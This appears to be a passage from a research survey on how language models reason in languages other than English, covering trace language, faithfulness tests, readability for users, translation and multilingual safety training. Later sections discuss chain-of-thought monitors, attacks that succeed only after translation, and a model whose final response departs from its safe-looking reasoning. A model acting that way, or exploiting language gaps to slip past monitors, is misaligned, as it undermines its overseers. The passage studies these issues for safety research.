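| AIME 2025 | 30.8% | 31.9% | 27.2% |
| OlymMATH, easier English set | 23.4% | 24.2% | 14.7% |

The last column averages the 12 other languages and counts outputs in the wrong language as errors. ExpLang's clearest benefit is that it follows instructions about which language to use. When told to use one of those 12 languages on MATH500, it did so 99.9% of the time, compared with 66.2% for the model trained only in English. That model's joint accuracy was 57.8%. ExpLang also did better in four languages it wasn't trained on, including Swahili, but there it used the requested language only about three-quarters of the time.

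The researchers also continued the first stage to the end of training, keeping the model practising in many languages. On AIME, this lowered accuracy from 31.9% to 25.6% when the model could choose its language, but raised it from 27.3% to 29.2% when the model was asked to reason in another language and did so. The other two tests showed the same trade-off. The stage that brings English back therefore helps users who only need an answer, but somewhat lowers accuracy for those who want the reasoning in their own language.

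## Who can read and check a reasoning trace that is written in English?

Developers and AI judges can usually check an English reasoning trace, but a user who reads only Swahili can't. Training a model to reason in Swahili lets that user read the trace but usually makes the model less accurate. Even a trace the user can read may not show how the model reached its answer. Accuracy scores don't show which mistakes a reader could have caught.

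Often only the user can catch a model's misreading of a question. Suppose a patient has an appointment at *saa mbili asubuhi* and asks a model in Swahili whether a bus arriving at 7:30 a.m. will be early enough. The phrase literally means "two o'clock in the morning", but Swahili speakers count the hours from about sunrise, so the appointment is at 8 a.m. A model that reads it as 2 a.m. will answer that the bus is too late. The patient would notice the mistake at once in a clear Swahili trace, while an English-speaking developer would see a valid comparison of two times.

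### How often users get a readable trace

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested how well models follow a request to reason in a particular language. Their benchmark, XReasoning, has 370 questions in 11 languages. It combines MGSM with harder questions from AIME and GPQA, which GPT-4o-mini translated from English. The researchers first just told the models which language to reason in. They then repeated the instruction but also began each trace with a sentence in that language, such as the Thai for "By request, I will start thinking in Thai", and let the model continue.

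| Model and test | Traces in the requested language: instruction only | With opening sentence | Accuracy: instruction only | With opening sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled 32B, MGSM | 94.0% | 98.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek-distilled 32B, GPQA | 42.3% | 96.6% | 40.3% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-distilled 32B, AIME | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, AIME | 32.9% | 95.8% | 44.8% | 29.6% |

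The larger distilled model could reason in the requested language on the easy problems of MGSM without losing accuracy, but on AIME the opening sentence reduced its number of correct answers by a third.

These averages include odd requests, such as reasoning in Thai about a French question. On AIME, when asked to reason in the language of the question, the distilled 32B model complied about two-thirds of the time, and almost always in German, Russian, Bengali and Telugu. But it used Swahili for only 25% of Swahili questions and French for 3% of French ones. On Japanese questions, it reasoned mostly in Chinese. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, also had trouble reasoning in French.

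Qi and colleagues published these results in May 2025, and later measurements show the problem has persisted. Zhao and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B general-knowledge questions and told it to think in the language of each question. For 12 of the 14 languages other than English (all but Arabic and Chinese), at most 5% of the sentences in its traces were in the question's language.

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) found Japanese in only 33% to 43% of Qwen3-8B's traces on three sets of Japanese questions. That count is generous, because a trace qualified if it contained a single character of hiragana, a Japanese script. A version of the model with extra training on Japanese text reached 53% to 73%. None of these studies measured the leading commercial models of 2026.

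Training can reliably change the language a model reasons in if the model is proficient enough in the new language. Jinnai took the version of Qwen3-8B with extra Japanese training, fine-tuned it on translated traces, then used GRPO with a reward for reasoning in Japanese. The resulting model, CAT-Thinking, used Japanese in every trace. The same method failed on the ordinary Qwen3-8B. After 15,000 steps, only 6 of 192 traces contained any Japanese, so the reward had almost nothing to reinforce.

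CAT-Thinking stayed competitive with models reasoning in English on most English tests but fell behind on the Japanese versions of GPQA and PolyMath. Jinnai suspects this is because most of its training questions were in English. All the models had a limit of 4,096 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of those that write longer traces. CAT-Thinking also reasons in Japanese when the question is in English, so English speakers who don't read Japanese can't check its reasoning.

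### Does the answer depend on the trace?

A trace in the right language can still reveal little about what the model did. CAT-Thinking began 84.8% of its traces with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem. Jinnai regards this opening as an accident of reinforcement learning, and it contains no information about the solution.

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Qi and colleagues didn't test faithfulness, but Zhao and colleagues did, by tampering with traces and checking whether the answers changed. They used Qwen3 models and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, mainly on MGSM in 11 languages, and began each trace with a sentence that steered the model into the question's language.

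In one experiment, they swapped traces between languages and asked the model to answer straight away. These are the results for the distilled model with 14 billion parameters:

| Language of the question | With the Swahili trace | With the English trace |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 26% | 85% |
| English | 33% | 86% |

The choice of trace mattered far more than the language of the question. But a trace usually contains the final result, so the model may have just copied it.

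The model handles Swahili badly, and the content of the Swahili traces was also poor. When the researchers translated these traces into English and gave them back to the model with the Swahili questions, accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%. When they did the same with Telugu traces, accuracy fell from 38% to 34%. The paper concludes that models make better use of traces in English, but these figures give little support to that conclusion.

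In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence of the trace. In the tray example, this might change the profit from 600 to 500. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the false number.

| Model | English | Chinese | Thai | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 56% | 71% | 59% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 12% | 59% | 61% | 60% |
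| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 70B | 24% | 7% | 56% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Zhao and colleagues treat a changed answer as a sign of faithfulness, and on that basis find that models rely more on traces outside English. The two larger distilled models fit this finding for Thai and Swahili, but the smallest doesn't. However, a model that repeats a number contradicting its own earlier steps isn't checking its work, so another explanation is that the 32-billion-parameter model may be better at detecting the contradiction in English.

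Qwen3's results show how hard such tests are to interpret. When the researchers removed the last third of each trace, its accuracy in English fell by 76 points, which suggests that it uses its traces. Yet it almost never repeated the false number. The researchers suggest that the test questions may have been in its training data, but if it had memorised the answers, removing part of the trace should not have lowered its accuracy. The correct result may instead have appeared more than once near the end of the trace, so that changing one copy had little effect.

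### Traces that point to a different answer

A reader can also check whether the reasoning supports the model's answer. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beg to Differ* for about 65,000 traces from six models answering multiple-choice questions, mostly about history and politics, in English and five other languages. The researchers translated the traces into English, removed the final answers and had an AI judge, Llama 4 Scout, infer which option the reasoning supported. They counted a trace as inconsistent if the judge's choice differed from the model's.

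| Model and answers included | English | Spanish | Hindi | Arabic | Ukrainian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, all | 3.0% | 2.6% | 7.8% | 5.8% | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, correct only | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning, all | 0.9% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning, correct only | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 6.3% |

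Ovalle and colleagues report that inconsistency is at least twice as common in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. They also warn that models can reach the right answer for the wrong reasons. But when the answer was correct, only Korean showed a clear difference. Most of the difference in Hindi, Arabic and Ukrainian came from wrong answers, where muddled reasoning is less surprising.

The judge is another reason for caution, because it chose the same option as human annotators in only 62.5% of 24 test cases. That is poor agreement for measuring differences of a few percentage points. The judge also appears to be wrong in one example that the paper presents as a faulty trace. The trace rejects option A because African economies have grown, and settles on D, which describes Africa as poor but growing steadily. The judge chose A but justified it with D's description.

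### Users and monitors

The best argument for giving users a trace in their own language is that they know what they meant and often know the local facts. Pupils, for whom Lundin and colleagues developed Fikiria, also need to follow the method. Qi and colleagues assume that readable traces increase trust and help people oversee models, but acknowledge that they didn't test this with users. Good Swahili alone isn't enough, since the native speakers who compared Fikiria with GPT-4o preferred GPT-4o's clearer explanations.

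Developers may have to check traces from users of a hundred languages, and they often use a monitor, a second model that reads traces and flags problems. AI judges tend to be more accurate in English, and a developer can confirm what a monitor flags only if someone on the team reads the language. Monitors may also misread numbers. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, found that the arithmetic accuracy of four large models fell by 66% to 87% on average when the digits were in other scripts, such as Bengali or Thai. Most of this evidence comes from grading answers and doing sums, and doesn't directly test how well a monitor detects misbehaviour in a language such as Swahili.

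Some researchers treat an English trace for a non-English question as a fault. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a legibility score that drops to zero if the trace isn't in the language of the prompt. It argues that a monitor should flag any unexpected change of language, but acknowledges that the rule may not suit models with a dominant reasoning language. Under this rule, nearly all of Qwen3-32B's traces for Thai questions would score zero, even though most developers could read them easily.

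### Translating the trace afterwards

One compromise is to let the model reason in English and then translate the trace for the user. This keeps the accuracy of English reasoning, and developers can still monitor the original. For widely used languages, the translation may be good enough. When a native Spanish speaker checked 30 traces that Ovalle and colleagues had translated from Spanish into English, only two had errors.

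The method can't correct a misreading of the question, though, and it may hide one. In the clinic example, the English trace would say the appointment is at two in the morning. A literal translation would turn this back into *saa mbili asubuhi*, so the patient would see the correct time next to a wrong conclusion.

Misreadings like this are common among models' mistakes. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) estimated the share of a model's wrong answers that came from translation errors while it reasoned in English. On MGSM, the share was 77% in low-resource languages and 30% in high-resource ones. On GPQA, it ranged from 33% to 44%. These are shares of the wrong answers only, so if a model got 10% of Swahili questions wrong, a 77% share would be about eight questions in every hundred. GPT-4o-mini classified the errors. Reasoning in English was still more accurate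 overall, despite the translation errors.

Giving the translator more context can help. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) starts with a system that translates the question into English, answers it in English and translates the answer back. In the revised version, the last step also receives the original question, the English trace and cultural context. Scores rose by ten points in simplified Chinese and Modern Standard Arabic, didn't change in French, Japanese or Korean, and fell by about three points in two Arabic dialects. The scores move in steps of 3.3 points, which suggests 30 questions per language, so each ten-point gain is about three questions.

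In some languages, the original question seems to be the most useful addition to the English answer in the last step. In Greek, the score was 86.7% with the original question added, but 26.7% with the English trace added instead. A translator given the patient's own words could catch that *saa mbili asubuhi* was mistranslated as 2 a.m.

Translated traces may also read worse than traces that a model writes directly in the target language. Anugraha and colleagues asked annotators to rate the factual correctness and logical coherence of traces in the training data for their AI judges. English traces scored highest, followed by traces written directly in the target language, then translated traces.

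Translation also can't add local considerations that the English reasoning never raised. Reasoning in the user's language might bring them in, and M2A improved on GeoFact-X questions about the user's own country. But Jinnai's results show that the language alone isn't enough. CAT-Thinking scored lower than the model it started from on moral judgements about everyday situations in Japan (86.7% against 88.3%) and on another Japanese cultural test (85.8% against 97.9%). It also did worse on moral questions from English-speaking countries, translated into Japanese, so Jinnai blames training that concentrated on mathematics, code and logic, which may have weakened social judgement in general.

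Even with perfect translation, users wouldn't all see the same reasoning. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* found that the steps behind a correct answer can change more when the question is asked in another language than when it is reworded in the same one. A Swahili speaker and an English speaker may therefore have to check different arguments for the same answer.

### Safety training with English traces

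The language of the trace also matters when developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Some methods teach a model to reason about a safety policy before it responds, and the example traces are usually in English. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, a five-week project by Al Sahili in 2026, tested whether such training carries over to Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi. The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and already reasoned in the user's language. The training data came from STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 English safety examples.

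The table shows how often an AI judge rated the responses to two sets of harmful requests as safe, averaged over English and the four other languages.

| Safety training | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English questions and traces | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated questions, English traces | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated questions and traces | 82.6% | 84.2% |

Training entirely in English helped a lot, but translating the questions helped much more. Al Sahili emphasises the benefit of translating the traces, yet that step added only 2.1 and 1.0 points. The experiment used one small model and an automated judge, so differences of that size could be noise. It also measured only the safety of responses, so a model that had learned to refuse harmless questions too would have appeared to improve.

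Larger studies also suggest that a model's safety in English poorly predicts its safety in other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) presents a set of harmful and harmless requests in 60 languages, with local names and details filled in. For several models, attacks that failed in English succeeded after translation, and the localised versions exposed further failures. Adding such data to safety training improved results in languages other than English.

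The response still needs checking even when the trace is monitored. *ACTR* (2026) describes how a model working in several languages can reason safely and then give a final response that doesn't match its reasoning. If the trace is in English and the response is in Swahili, a monitor that reads only the trace would miss the text the user receives.
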